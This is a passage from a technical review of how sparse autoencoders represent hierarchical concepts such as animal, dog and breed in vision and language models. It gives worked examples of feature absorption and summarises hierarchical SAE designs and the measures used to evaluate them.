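An animal feature with a gap for dogs still fires on cats and birds. If every animal has a feature of its own, the animal feature has nothing left to do. Suppose each animal image shows one of n species, and the network represents species i as a + d_i, where all the directions are perpendicular and have length 1. A dictionary that matches the network needs n + 1 features, has two of them active on each image, and has an L1 cost of 2. The alternative is one feature per species:

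m_i = (a + d_i)/√2

A dictionary with one feature for each kind of animal also reconstructs every image perfectly. It needs only n features, and each image activates just one of them, with an L1 penalty of √2. This dictionary has no feature for animals in general, although the network's vector for every animal contains the shared component a. ImageNet resembles this case because every animal photograph is labeled with one of 398 animal classes.

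The same network gives a broad feature if the dictionary is small. If the dictionary has room for only one animal feature and all species are equally common, the direction with the lowest reconstruction error is the sum of a and the average of all the d_i. This feature fires on every animal, and it leaves an average squared error of 1 − 1/n because it reconstructs every species identically. Enlarging the dictionary therefore replaces the animal feature with species features.

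A mid-sized dictionary has to group some species together. With r features for n species and one feature active per image, the lowest average error is 1 − r/n, however the species are grouped. A feature for ten dog breeds therefore reduces the error no more than a feature for ten random animals, unless the breeds share a further direction that other animals lack. If a mid-sized dictionary does group dog breeds together, the network's vectors for those breeds are probably more similar to one another than to the vectors for other animals.

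Even without an animal feature, the category leaves a trace in the angles. For any two species features,

m_i · m_j = (a · a)/2 = 1/2

so their directions are 60° apart, while features with nothing in common are perpendicular. More levels give more angles. If the network represents each breed as animal + dog + breed, and each bird species as animal + bird + species, all with equal weights, then two dog breeds have a cosine similarity of 2/3. A dog and a bird have 1/3, and a dog and a teapot have 0. A flat dictionary can thus preserve a whole tree in the angles between its features. Averaging the features in a cluster even recovers the parent approximately: for ten species features, the average has a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with a. Real clusters would be less regular, because the shared and separate parts need not have equal weights.

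### What an optimal dictionary can contain

These examples compare particular dictionaries. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, instead asks what must be true of any dictionary that minimises the loss. The analysis covers the standard problem of choosing directions D, a constant c and a code z for each input so as to minimise the average of

‖Dz + c − x‖² + 2λ‖z‖₁

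where activations can't be negative and every direction has length 1. The codes don't have to come from an encoder, so this is an ideal that a real SAE may only approach. Dorrell makes no assumption about how the data arose, and in particular doesn't assume that the network is built from sparse features.

The main result is a necessary condition for a local minimum, meaning a solution that no small change improves. For two features, "dog" and "labrador", it works as follows. Take every image on which "dog" is off. For each one, subtract the labrador feature's average activation over the whole dataset from its activation on that image, and scale the results so that the lowest possible value is −1. If θ is the angle between the two directions, then −cos θ must lie within the range of these numbers. (The full condition treats all features at once. It requires the list of negative cosines between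 "dog" and every feature to be a weighted average of the corresponding lists of activations.)

Unrelated features easily satisfy the condition, because each varies widely while the other is off. But if "labrador" fires only when "dog" does, "labrador" is off on all the selected images, and every number is −1. The condition becomes cos θ = 1, so the two directions must be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain two different features in a strict parent–child relation.

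Splitting and absorption both avoid the problem by making the features mutually exclusive. Dorrell describes absorption as a form of splitting in which the former parent becomes a feature for "none of the other subcategories". Mutually exclusive features that are each off at least half the time satisfy the condition whatever the angle between them, so clusters of species features 60° apart can be stable.

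Dorrell concludes that splitting is probably not evidence against hierarchies in neural networks, because optimal dictionaries would split them. However, the theorem excludes only strict hierarchies. In the two-feature case, a single image on which "labrador" fires at or above its average strength while "dog" is off is enough to allow perpendicular directions. A dictionary can also satisfy the theorem's condition without being optimal, and Chanin and colleagues still found partial absorption when 5% of the child's appearances were exceptions to the hierarchy. When a dictionary fails the condition, the theorem shows that some change would improve it, but not how large that change would be.

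Dorrell also tested a real SAE, trained on one layer of the language model GPT-2 small. On the kind of text used in training, no pair among about 3,700 features broke the condition. Violations appeared when Dorrell applied the same SAE to French and German Wikipedia or to computer code, and they tended to be hierarchical. On French Wikipedia, for example, a feature for French loan words was active whenever a certain grammatical feature was. Similarly, if researchers trained an SAE on ImageNet and tested it on a very different collection of images, some of the nested features might reflect the change of data rather than a hierarchy the SAE had learned.

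### Can the parent come back?

Dorrell shows that as the dictionary grows, splitting under the L1 penalty can continue until each training input has its own feature. If two features are active on an image, a single feature pointing at that image's vector fits it equally well with less total activation. Inputs that lie in the same direction from c can share a feature, and those very close to c need none. For ImageNet, one feature per training image would mean about 1.28 million features, roughly a hundred times as many as Olson and colleagues used. On this analysis, the features in an unlimited dictionary would correspond to training inputs rather than to the ideal features that Bricken and colleagues had in mind.

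Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reach a more hopeful conclusion from different assumptions. They suppose that a network's vectors really are sums of a few "atomic" features. In their theorem about hierarchies, these come in families of one parent and two children, such as "pet", "dog" and "cat". The other main assumptions are:

- Every input has exactly K active features, and each active family contributes its parent and one child.
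- The strengths of the active features vary freely between 0 and 1, with no combination of strengths too rare or too common.
- Both children occur reasonably often, and no family always accompanies another.
- The learned dictionary may use up to K features per input, and its reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible.

Let p be the share of inputs on which a given family is active. For a dictionary of m features, let T be the sum of these shares over all families outside the m/3 (rounded down) most common. By the theorem, if p is at least a constant times T, the dictionary contains separate features that fire on nearly the same inputs as the parent and each child. The constant depends on how close the match must be, but not on m. Since T shrinks as m grows, large enough dictionaries recover the parents of common families along with their children.

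The pet family is the species example with n = 2, but the parent disappeared in the species example, so the different outcome must come from the assumptions. First, the loss here has no L1 penalty, so a dictionary gains nothing by using fewer than K features, and a free place has nothing else to represent. Second, the strengths vary. If a dog's vector is s · a + t · d, the single feature (a + d)/√2 fits it exactly only when s = t. When s and t vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the average squared error is 1/12, or one eighth of the vector's average squared length. A second feature removes the error, and sharing one animal feature across all the species requires the fewest features.

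Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn text into vectors. For one of the models, they followed the feature that best matched "starts with the letter a". For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of inputs with that beginning on which the feature fired.

| Features in the SAE | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
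| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In the middle dictionary, narrower features for "ab", "ap" and "as" took over much of the broad feature's role. In the largest, the broad feature returned and the narrower ones remained. But the largest SAE also had 128 active features per input, compared with 32 in the two smaller ones. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest, the dip disappeared. They suggest that the main cause of splitting may be too low a limit on active features, rather than dictionary size. This could also explain why Chanin and colleagues saw more absorption in sparser SAEs.

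Peng and colleagues also report that about 70% of the directions in their SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE. Their threshold for a match, a cosine similarity of 0.7, is a little too generous. In the calculation with dogs, the pure animal direction a and the absorbing dog direction (a + d)/√2 have a cosine similarity of 0.707, so an animal feature would count as a match for a dog feature. Their comparison of when features fire avoids this problem and gives 60% for one model and 66% for the other. Many features of the small dictionaries therefore seem to survive in larger ones, rather than simply being replaced by narrower features.

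Whether vision models meet the theorem's conditions must be tested. Photographs differ in how many things they show, so a fixed K is unrealistic, though Peng and colleagues found in simulations that K need not be exactly right. How the components' strengths vary may matter more. If the strength of an image's "animal" component varies independently of its "dog" component, a separate animal feature is useful even in a large dictionary, but if the two rise and fall together, one combined feature is enough.

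### Missing parents and families of children

A missing animal feature is therefore weak evidence against a hierarchy in the network, especially when the SAE allows few active features. Partial losses can also lower the taxonomy scores. An animal feature that lost only the 118 dog classes to absorption would still fire on the other 280 animal classes in ImageNet. Its coverage would be 0.70, just below the lower of the two thresholds that Olson and colleagues used. Inspecting the feature's images might not reveal the loss, since a page of cats, birds and fish looks like good evidence of an animal feature.

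A cluster of dog features also doesn't prove that the network represents "dog" as a category of its own. If n directions are all 60° apart in a space with more than n dimensions, there are always perpendicular directions a and d_1 to d_n such that each of the original directions equals (a + d_i)/√2. A network that had learned n similar-looking breeds, with no separate step for "dog", could therefore produce the same activation vectors as one that built every breed from a shared dog component. Training a dictionary on those vectors couldn't distinguish the two networks. They would differ in how they compute the shared component and whether later layers use it, which is why Chanin and colleagues' removal of the "starts with S" component was more informative than the angle alone.

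The similarity may not come from training. Bricken and colleagues checked this by shuffling the weights of their language model and training a dictionary on the result. Many features of the shuffled model fired on single words, and the rest mostly made little sense, so they concluded that training had added structure beyond that of the text. The same control matters even more for images, because photographs of dogs resemble one another before any network has processed them. If a vision model with shuffled weights also produced a cluster of dog features, the cluster in the trained model would be weak evidence of what the model had learned.

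## Dictionaries designed to produce a hierarchy

An ordinary SAE tends to lose broad features because its sparsity term favours describing a dog with one feature instead of two. Researchers have tried to correct this by changing the training loss, the encoder or the dictionary. This section covers five such SAEs and a method that searches an existing tree of categories. Three of the SAEs (the Matryoshka SAE with nested sets of features, the hierarchical SAE and the Tree SAE) were developed on language models, and their papers include no results on images.

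### Nested sets of features

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its features in a fixed order and makes the early ones work without the later ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 65,536 features and five cut-off points, at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. For each cut-off m, the SAE rebuilds the activation vector from the first m features only:

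x̂_m = c + z₁d₁ + … + z_m d_m

The loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions:

L = Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖², summed over the cut-offs m

There is also a small extra term to revive features that have stopped firing. A variant of TopK limits the average number of active features per input across a batch, instead of fixing the number for each input.

The species example, in which the network represents species i as a + d_i, shows why this favours broad features. With ten species and room for only one feature, a dictionary does best with a broad feature, a plus the average of the d_i. This leaves an average error of 0.9, compared with 1.8 for a feature that fires on a single species. The first cut-off limits the early features in the same way, even when the whole dictionary is large. Later features can then add what is specific to each species.

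The extra reconstructions also penalize absorption. In the earlier example, where dogs were 20% of the animal images, an ordinary SAE lowered its L1 term by about 0.12 if its animal feature stopped firing on dogs. Suppose the first cut-off falls between the animal feature and the dog feature. If the animal feature fires on dogs, the early reconstruction misses only d and has an error of 1 on each dog. If it doesn't, the early reconstruction misses everything and has an error of 2. Over the whole collection, absorption therefore adds 0.2 to the loss. With an L1 penalty on the full code, absorption would lower the total loss only if the weight λ were above about 1.7, which is strong enough to shrink an activation of 1 to about 0.15.

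This protection depends on where the cut-offs fall. If the animal and dog features are both among the first 2,048, every reconstruction includes both, and the loss does nothing to stop absorption. Bussmann and colleagues also tried new random cut-offs for each batch, which would separate more pairs, but fixed cut-offs gave slightly better scores on the larger of their two language models.

On artificial data with a known tree of 20 features, an ordinary SAE's parent features stopped firing when their children were present, while the Matryoshka SAE's parent features kept firing. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 features had one for female words, including names. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had both a "Lily" feature and a general female-words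 feature that still fired on "Lily".

On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 active features on average, they repeated the first-letter test that Chanin and colleagues had used to discover absorption:

| | Standard SAE (BatchTopK) | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The price was a slightly worse reconstruction and about 50% more training time.

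The method assumes very little about the shape of the hierarchy. The researcher chooses the size of each level, but the method doesn't link features in one level to features in another. A feature after the first cut-off needn't be a child of any feature before it, so researchers have to look for parents and children afterwards.

The early features are also the ones that reduce the error most, and these aren't necessarily the most general. ImageNet has 118 dog classes and only two plant classes under "organism", with roughly equal numbers of images in each class. If the "dog" and "plant" components of the activation vectors were equally strong, a dog feature would remove 59 times as much error as a plant feature. A Matryoshka SAE trained on ImageNet could therefore put "dog" on an earlier level than "plant", although "plant" is the more general category.

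### Nested numbers of active features

The other Matryoshka design does come from work on images. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, reconstruct each activation vector several times from the same dictionary, with more active features each time. The numbers of active features, k, are powers of two up to the size of the dictionary. The loss is

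L = Σ α_k ‖x − x̂_k‖², summed over the values of k

where x̂_k uses the k most active features on that image. The weights α_k are either all equal or larger for small k, which favours sparser codes. The k most active features always include those chosen for smaller k, and Zaigrajew and colleagues argue that small values therefore capture coarse concepts and large ones add detail.

However, the species example shows that a reconstruction with few active features favours narrow features whenever the dictionary has room for them. The SAE can draw its few active features from the whole dictionary, and a single species feature reconstructs its images perfectly, while a broad animal feature leaves an error. In the design with nested sets, the first reconstruction has to cover all images with the same few features, which makes them broad.

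The order also differs from image to image. A feature can be the strongest on one photograph and the fortieth strongest on another, so it has no fixed level.

Zaigrajew and colleagues trained their SAEs on CLIP vectors for about three million captioned photographs and evaluated them on ImageNet. An SAE with 6,144 features and more weight on small k left only 0.7% of the variance unexplained. About 17% of its features, or roughly 1,050, were active on an average image. That is more than the 768 numbers in a CLIP vector, so the full code isn't sparse enough to give a short, readable list of features. Researchers can keep only the strongest features, but this increases the error.

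To check for hierarchical structure, Zaigrajew and colleagues rebuilt each vector from its strongest features, adding more and more of them. The reconstruction kept improving, while reconstructions from TopK SAEs stopped improving soon after they passed the number of features used in training. This shows that the list of features can be cut off at many points, but it doesn't test whether the early features are broader categories. Principal component analysis, a standard method for compressing data, also gives a better reconstruction with each added component, and its components need not be categories. Zaigrajew and colleagues matched more than 120 features to named concepts, including "smile", "bearded", "trio" and "germany", but didn't arrange them into broader and narrower concepts.

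### Picking one feature at a time

An ordinary SAE computes all its activations in one step. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replaced this with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses features one after another. The matching-pursuit SAE, or MP-SAE, starts with the activation vector, minus a constant, as its remainder r. It then repeats three steps:

1. Find the feature whose direction d_j has the largest dot product with r.
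2. Record that dot product as the activation z_j.
3. Subtract z_j d_j from r.

Suppose the vector for a corgi photograph is 3a + 2d + p, where a stands for "animal", d for what distinguishes dogs from other animals, and p for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. If these are perpendicular unit vectors and the dictionary contains all three, encoding goes as follows:

| Step | Overlap with a | Overlap with d | Overlap with p | Feature chosen | Squared error left |
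|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | animal | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | dog | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | corgi details | 0 |

The vector's squared length starts at 14, and each step reduces it by the square of the chosen activation. A researcher can therefore stop early and keep a coarser description, in this case "animal" or "animal, dog".

Subtraction helps most when a narrow feature's direction overlaps with a broad one. If the corgi direction p had a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the animal direction a, an animal component of strength 3 would produce a response of 0.9 along p, even in a photograph of a cat. An ordinary encoder has to learn weights that cancel this response, whereas matching pursuit subtracts the animal component before it computes the response along p.

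But the algorithm goes from broad to narrow only if the broad component is the strongest and no feature in the dictionary matches the vector better. If the dictionary also had a flat corgi feature pointing along the whole vector, (3a + 2d + p)/√14, its overlap with the vector would be √14, or about 3.74, compared with 3 for the animal feature. Matching pursuit would choose the corgi feature first and finish in one step. Training rewards good reconstruction within a limited number of steps, so it favors flat features in an MP-SAE for much the same reason as in a TopK SAE.

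Costa and colleagues compared the MP-SAE with three other SAEs on an artificial tree of 20 concepts: eleven parents, three of which had three children each. Concepts on different levels were perpendicular, while those on the same level could overlap, an arrangement Costa and colleagues call conditional orthogonality. They varied the overlap and took the median of ten runs for each setting. At low overlap, the ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed parents into their children. A Matryoshka SAE, which uses nested sets, kept the levels apart but made the directions of siblings point partly away from each other. The MP-SAE recovered both the levels and the similarity between siblings at low to moderate overlap. At high overlap it became less accurate on both, and in the most extreme settings it preserved the levels at the expense of the similarities.

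The loss probably explains the Matryoshka result. As in the species example, including the average of the children's directions in the early parent feature lowers its error, and the child features then have to correct for that average. If n siblings have perpendicular directions of equal length, subtracting their average leaves directions with a pairwise cosine similarity of −1/(n − 1), or −0.5 for three children. A Matryoshka SAE might therefore make corgis and beagles look like opposites even if the network only represents them as different.

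The experiments on vision models tested hierarchy less directly. Costa and colleagues trained SAEs on the last layers of CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP (an encoder similar to CLIP) and a standard vision transformer, using ImageNet's training images and 25 features for each entry of the activation vector. On all four models, the MP-SAE explained more variance than the other SAEs with the same number of active features. On DINOv2, the MP-SAE's error also fell with every extra feature allowed after training, whereas a TopK SAE's error could rise.

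They then measured how strongly features overlap by adding up the cosine similarities between one feature and a group of others. The MP-SAE's whole dictionary overlapped more than a standard one, but the features it used on the same image overlapped less. This fits a hierarchy in which "animal" and "dog" are perpendicular while different breeds resemble each other. The algorithm could equally produce this result, because subtracting a feature makes the remainder perpendicular to it, so similar features are unlikely to be chosen next. None of these tests established whether a dog feature fired together with breed features.

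### A small dictionary under each parent

Conditional orthogonality comes from research on language models. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), Park and colleagues proposed that a model represents a narrow category as its parent plus a separate vector:

v_corgi = v_dog + v_(corgi given dog)

The second vector is perpendicular to the first, so (v_corgi − v_dog) · v_dog = 0. Therefore, making "dog" more specific doesn't change how strongly the vector expresses "dog". The vectors for different breeds lie at the corners of a shape in a small subspace, such as a triangle for three breeds or a tetrahedron for four. This is the hierarchical code from the start of the report, with an added condition on the angles between vectors.

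Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, built this structure into the hierarchical SAE, or H-SAE. A top-level dictionary holds the broad features, and each of them has a small dictionary of its own, which they call an expert. Encoding works as follows:

1. The top-level SAE selects the k most active broad features.
2. For each one, the H-SAE projects the activation vector into that feature's subspace, which has four or eight dimensions.
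3. The expert selects a single narrow feature there.
4. The H-SAE projects the result back and adds it to the broad feature's contribution.

The reconstruction is

x̂ = Σ (z_j d_j + e_j), summed over the active broad features j

where e_j is the expert's contribution. If the broad feature is "dog", its expert might add the vector for "corgi given dog". A narrow feature cannot fire without its parent, because the expert runs only when the parent is active.

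The main part of the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + 0.1 · ‖x − x̂_top‖²

in which x̂_top uses the broad features alone. The second term is there so that the broad features describe the input themselves instead of merely switching experts on. It plays the same role as the first cut-off in a Matryoshka SAE, with a tenth of the weight. Muchane and colleagues also add a small sparsity penalty and a term that discourages duplicate broad features.

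The H-SAE paper explains the idea with corgis and dogs, but its experiments used text rather than images. The H-SAE was trained on one billion activation vectors from Gemma 2 2B, with 32 broad features active at a time and 16 or 64 narrow features under each. It reconstructed the vectors better than a TopK SAE with the same number of top-level features and had less absorption. It also had fewer separate features for the same thing in different languages. The eight strongest features on an English sentence and the eight strongest on its French translation differed by 8.4 features on average, compared with 9.8 for the TopK SAE. A difference of 16 would mean the two sets had no features in common.

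In the published examples, the narrower features are related to the broad one but aren't always subcategories of it. A broad feature for marriage has narrower ones for divorce, engagement and marriage, though a divorce isn't a kind of marriage. A feature for the Bay Area has a narrower one for Stanford, which is a place within it. A child feature in an H-SAE is whatever best completes its parent's reconstruction, so a vision model's dog feature might have children for ears or grass as easily as for breeds.

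The H-SAE's fixed shape would be a problem for ImageNet too. It has only two levels, so it can't represent animal, dog and corgi as a chain. With 16 children, a single dog feature could cover at most 16 of the 118 breeds, and even with 64 it would cover just over half. The rest would need more top-level dog features, which is the splitting the design is meant to prevent. Only one child per parent can be active at a time, which suits breeds, since a dog usually belongs to one, but not properties that can occur together, such as being wet and facing left.

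### Learning which feature belongs under which

In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) allow more than two levels, and the number of children each feature has is learned during training. They also developed their method on language models, mainly GPT-2 small.

Cao and colleagues start from a problem with how researchers usually find parents and children in a finished dictionary. The usual measure, activation coverage, is the share of a child's firings on which the parent fires as well:

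coverage = (inputs on which both fire) / (inputs on which the child fires)

A feature that fires very often has high coverage of almost any child feature. One feature in the study fired on 20% of all tokens (words or pieces of words) and had no recognisable meaning, yet it appeared to be the parent of many unrelated features. Another feature, which responded to expressions of time such as "today" and "morning", had perfect coverage of a feature for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" because it fired weakly on those words. Image features could produce false parents in the same way. If a feature for slight blur fires on most photographs, a coverage rule could place the features for corgis and teapots under it.

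They therefore add a reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe to detect the inputs on which the child fires, and take the probe's direction, d*, as the direction of the child's concept. The score is the smaller of two overlaps:

S = min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent)

A corgi's full vector contains an animal component, so a true animal feature should overlap with d*, while a blur feature should not. The reconstruction test can't replace a measure of coverage, because an animal feature that never fires on dogs due to absorption still points in the animal direction and can pass.

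The Tree SAE divides its dictionary of features into ordered layers, which are separate from the network's layers. Each feature either is a root or has a parent in an earlier layer. The SAE sets a child's activation to zero unless its parent is active, which guarantees full coverage. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors after the first layer, after the first two, and so on, as a Matryoshka SAE does with nested sets of features. Cao and colleagues prove that this loss, together with the tree, makes parents align with their children's concepts.

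Some children end up under parents that rarely fire, so the training procedure periodically moves children that have gone unused for more than 10 million tokens. It adds up the training loss on the inputs where each parent fires and gives more children to parents with larger totals. For example, if "dog" has a total of 90, "teapot" has a total of 30, and there are four children to assign, three go to "dog" and one to "teapot", which gives 30 units of loss per child.

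The number of branches a category gets therefore depends on how often it appears and how poorly the dictionary reconstructs it. On ImageNet, this rule would probably give dogs many child features because the organisers included so many breeds. Those extra features wouldn't show that the network divides dogs more finely than other animals.

In their tests, the pairs in the Tree SAE's structure satisfied both conditions more often than pairs found by coverage in other SAEs. MP-SAEs also showed more absorption than TopK SAEs, which fits the calculation with the flat corgi feature. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they did divide up the parent's inputs. But the Tree SAE had many dead features, and some of its pairs still failed the reconstruction condition.

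### Searching a tree of named categories

Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, begin with the tree instead of trying to discover one. For ImageNet they use WordNet, which gives them up to 14 levels and as many as 25 branches at one node. Their method, HCEP, doesn't train a dictionary. It calculates one from CLIP's activation vectors:

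1. The vector for each class is the average over that class's images.
2. The vector for each broader category is the average of its children's vectors.
3. Each dictionary direction is the difference between a category and its parent.

Adding up the directions along a path gives the vector at the end of it. In a simplified tree,

corgi = animal + (dog − animal) + (corgi − dog)

To describe a new image, HCEP starts at the root and considers only the children of the category it has reached. It adds the direction that best matches the part of the image not yet described, recalculates the strengths of all the directions chosen so far, and goes down another level. A wrong choice near the top would confine every later choice to the wrong branch, so HCEP keeps several candidate paths, up to 32 on ImageNet, and selects the one with the smallest error. Standard orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) uses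 the same dictionary but can choose directions from anywhere in the tree, so it might describe a cat as both an animal and a vehicle.

Nguyen and colleagues measured concept recovery by precision, the share of selected categories that lie on the correct path, and recall, the share of the correct path that the method selected. They first tested HCEP on artificial data from a tree with seven levels, three branches at each node and 2,187 classes. HCEP had higher precision and recall than OMP.

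The real photographs came from ImageNet, CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small images) and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On all three, HCEP recovered concepts with higher precision and recall than the other interpretable methods, and classified images about as accurately. The other methods included both OMP and a nearest-neighbour search down the same tree, as well as a concept bottleneck model, which learns to predict concepts from labelled images and then uses them to predict the class. With few training images per class on ImageNet, HCEP was also more accurate than all of them. Repeating the experiment with SigLIP and 12 images per class gave similar gains in precision and recall.

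HCEP can score well on concept recovery even when it gets the class wrong, because the paths in a tree share their broader concepts. If the correct path is animal, mammal, dog, corgi and HCEP returns animal, mammal, dog, beagle, precision and recall are both 0.75. HCEP also returns only valid WordNet paths, while OMP can score lower by mixing branches. The scores show that searching the supplied tree is a good way to find a path in it, without establishing whether CLIP uses the same path.

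Nguyen and colleagues also examined whether CLIP's vectors have the geometry that Park and colleagues described. The difference between a child's vector and its parent's was nearly perpendicular to the parent's, which was not true of random pairs. Averaging explains at least part of this result. If a parent's vector is the plain average of its children's, the dot products between the parent and the child–parent differences always add up to zero, even for an invented category containing corgis, teapots and daisies. Nguyen and colleagues also found that most WordNet branches formed tight clusters, separate from other branches. This is better evidence that CLIP's similarities follow the tree, because averaging alone doesn't separate a group from things outside it.

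The directions can be less like categories than their names suggest. Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-5 write short descriptions of how child categories differ from their parent categories, then looked for the descriptions whose CLIP vectors were closest to each direction. For "polar bear" minus "bear", the ten closest included white winter fur and a white cue ball, so the direction seems to represent whiteness more than anything specific to polar bears.

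HCEP depends on having a good tree. The ImageNet tree came from WordNet, but the researchers generated the CIFAR-100 tree with a language model, and they acknowledge that such a tree can contain inconsistencies. They also assume that every image belongs to a class in the tree. A useful control would be to scramble the tree, recalculate the averages and repeat the search. If HCEP recovered paths in the scrambled tree equally well, its success on WordNet would not be evidence of how CLIP groups the classes.

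### Why the output needs an outside check

A method that rewards a broad-to-narrow order will return an order even when there is no hierarchy to find. Suppose a collection contains 60% teapots, 30% daisies and 10% corgis, and a network represents them by three perpendicular vectors of length 1. No class is a subcategory of another, and all pairs are equally similar. A Matryoshka SAE is trained on these vectors with cut-offs after one, two and three features, ignoring the constant c. The first feature reduces the error most if it represents teapots, which leaves an average error of 0.4. Adding daisies reduces the error to 0.1, and adding corgis reduces it to zero. The SAE's three levels only rank the classes by how common they are.

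In an H-SAE or a Tree SAE, the encoder lets a child fire only when its parent does. Full coverage in these dictionaries is therefore no evidence of a hierarchy in the network, although it would be informative in an ordinary SAE. Similarly, the features that an MP-SAE uses together overlap little partly because the encoder subtracts each feature's contribution before choosing the next, and HCEP takes its valid paths from WordNet.

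A useful check must measure something that the method didn't enforce or reward. In their iNaturalist test, Pach and colleagues compared a Matryoshka SAE's levels with a biological classification it had not seen, and found a weak match. Researchers could also use the control with shuffled weights, or train the SAE again on the same network. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training doesn't guarantee the same useful features in every run or at every level of sparsity. If an animal feature with dogs beneath it appears in one run but not the next, the tree may reflect the training run more than the network.

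## Testing whether the hierarchies hold together

Most researchers who design a hierarchical SAE test it with their own measures, so their results are hard to compare. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on six types of SAE, using images. Most types produced some sensible groups of parent and child features, but the groups were usually only two levels deep, and many parents grew weaker as their children grew stronger. The number of groups also depended heavily on the type of SAE, even with the same encoder and photographs.

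### Building a graph from co-activation

Only one of the six SAEs has a built-in tree. For the others, Grandien and colleagues used a method from Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, which looks for features that fire together. If the dog feature fires nearly every time the corgi feature does, it is a candidate parent. The reverse doesn't hold, because the dog feature also fires on other breeds. The strength of a link from parent p to child c is

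C(p, c) = (sum of z_c over inputs where both fire) / (sum of z_c over inputs where c fires)

This measure is the activation coverage that Cao and colleagues criticised, except that strong firings of the child count for more. Suppose a corgi feature fires on three images with strengths 6, 3 and 1, and the dog feature fires on the first two. Plain coverage is 2/3, but weighted coverage is (6 + 3)/(6 + 3 + 1) = 9/10. The researcher keeps every link whose weighted coverage reaches a chosen threshold. Wittenmayer and colleagues inspected the resulting graphs and chose 0.75, the lowest value that avoided spurious children.

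The CFM system applies a Matryoshka SAE with 8,192 features to CLIP's vectors for image patches. It uses patches because whole images can create false links between features. For example, if most cows stand in fields, a field feature could become the parent of a cow feature.

Using patches also keeps "wheel" from becoming the parent of "car", as it could in a graph built from whole images. A car feature that fires all over the car will also fire on the wheel patches, which makes "car" the parent. The CFM graph for "motor car" contains alloy wheels, with rims one level further down. It also contains military vehicles, which have a second parent, "military service". The graph therefore includes both kinds and parts, as Wittenmayer and colleagues intended. Some links are neither, such as those from "electricity" to solar panels and charging.

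Wittenmayer and colleagues tested whether people see these relations by showing online annotators 990 linked pairs of features and 110 random pairs. The annotators rated most linked pairs as mostly or fully related. But they rated only how closely the features were related, so a cow and a field could score well even though neither is a kind of the other. The researchers also excluded anyone who rated a random pair above 3 out of 5, so the remaining ratings don't show how often an ordinary annotator would see a relation in a random pair.

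They tested direction separately by giving 1,000 linked pairs of features to GPT-5.5. The model judged both features coherent in 727 pairs and found a clear parent–child relation in 376 of those, counting a part as a child of the whole. Its choice of parent matched the graph in 300 of the 376, far more than the roughly 188 expected by chance. However, it found no clear parent–child relation in nearly half of the coherent pairs.

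### Six measures of a hierarchy

Grandien and colleagues list requirements for a good hierarchy and give a measure for each. In the table, M is the monosemanticity score from the iNaturalist test. The score is higher when a feature's images are more alike.

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Parents are more abstract than children | Share of pairs with M(parent) < M(child) |
| Siblings are alike | Average cosine similarity between the children's typical image vectors |
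| A child implies its parent | P(parent fires, given that the child fires) |
| The parent is at least as strong as the child | P(z_parent ≥ z_child, given that both fire) |
| Parents are often refined | P(at least one child fires, given that the parent fires) |
| Strengths rise together | Rank correlation between z_parent and the strongest child, on images where a child fires |

A child's typical image vector is the average of the encoder's vectors for the 20 images that activate it most, weighted by activation.

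The third and last measures can give opposite verdicts on the same features. In this invented example, a dog feature has two children, for corgis and beagles:

| Image | Dog | Corgi | Beagle | Strongest child | Dog minus strongest child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | −4 |

The corgi feature fires on three images and the beagle feature on two, and the dog feature fires on all five. Both children therefore have a perfect implication score of 1. For the rank correlation, the invented strengths run from 1 to 5 in both columns, so they can serve as ranks. The squared differences add up to 16 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 16 = 38, and Spearman's formula for n images gives

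1 − 6 · 38 / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 228/120 = −0.9

The dog feature is always present, but it fades as the evidence for a breed gets stronger.

The monosemanticity score is low for abstract parents but also for unrelated images, so the abstractness measure can rate a noisy parent as abstract. The sibling measure also relies on the encoder's own vectors, so it tests whether the encoder places the children close together, which may not match a person's judgement.

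### What the six SAEs produced on CLIP

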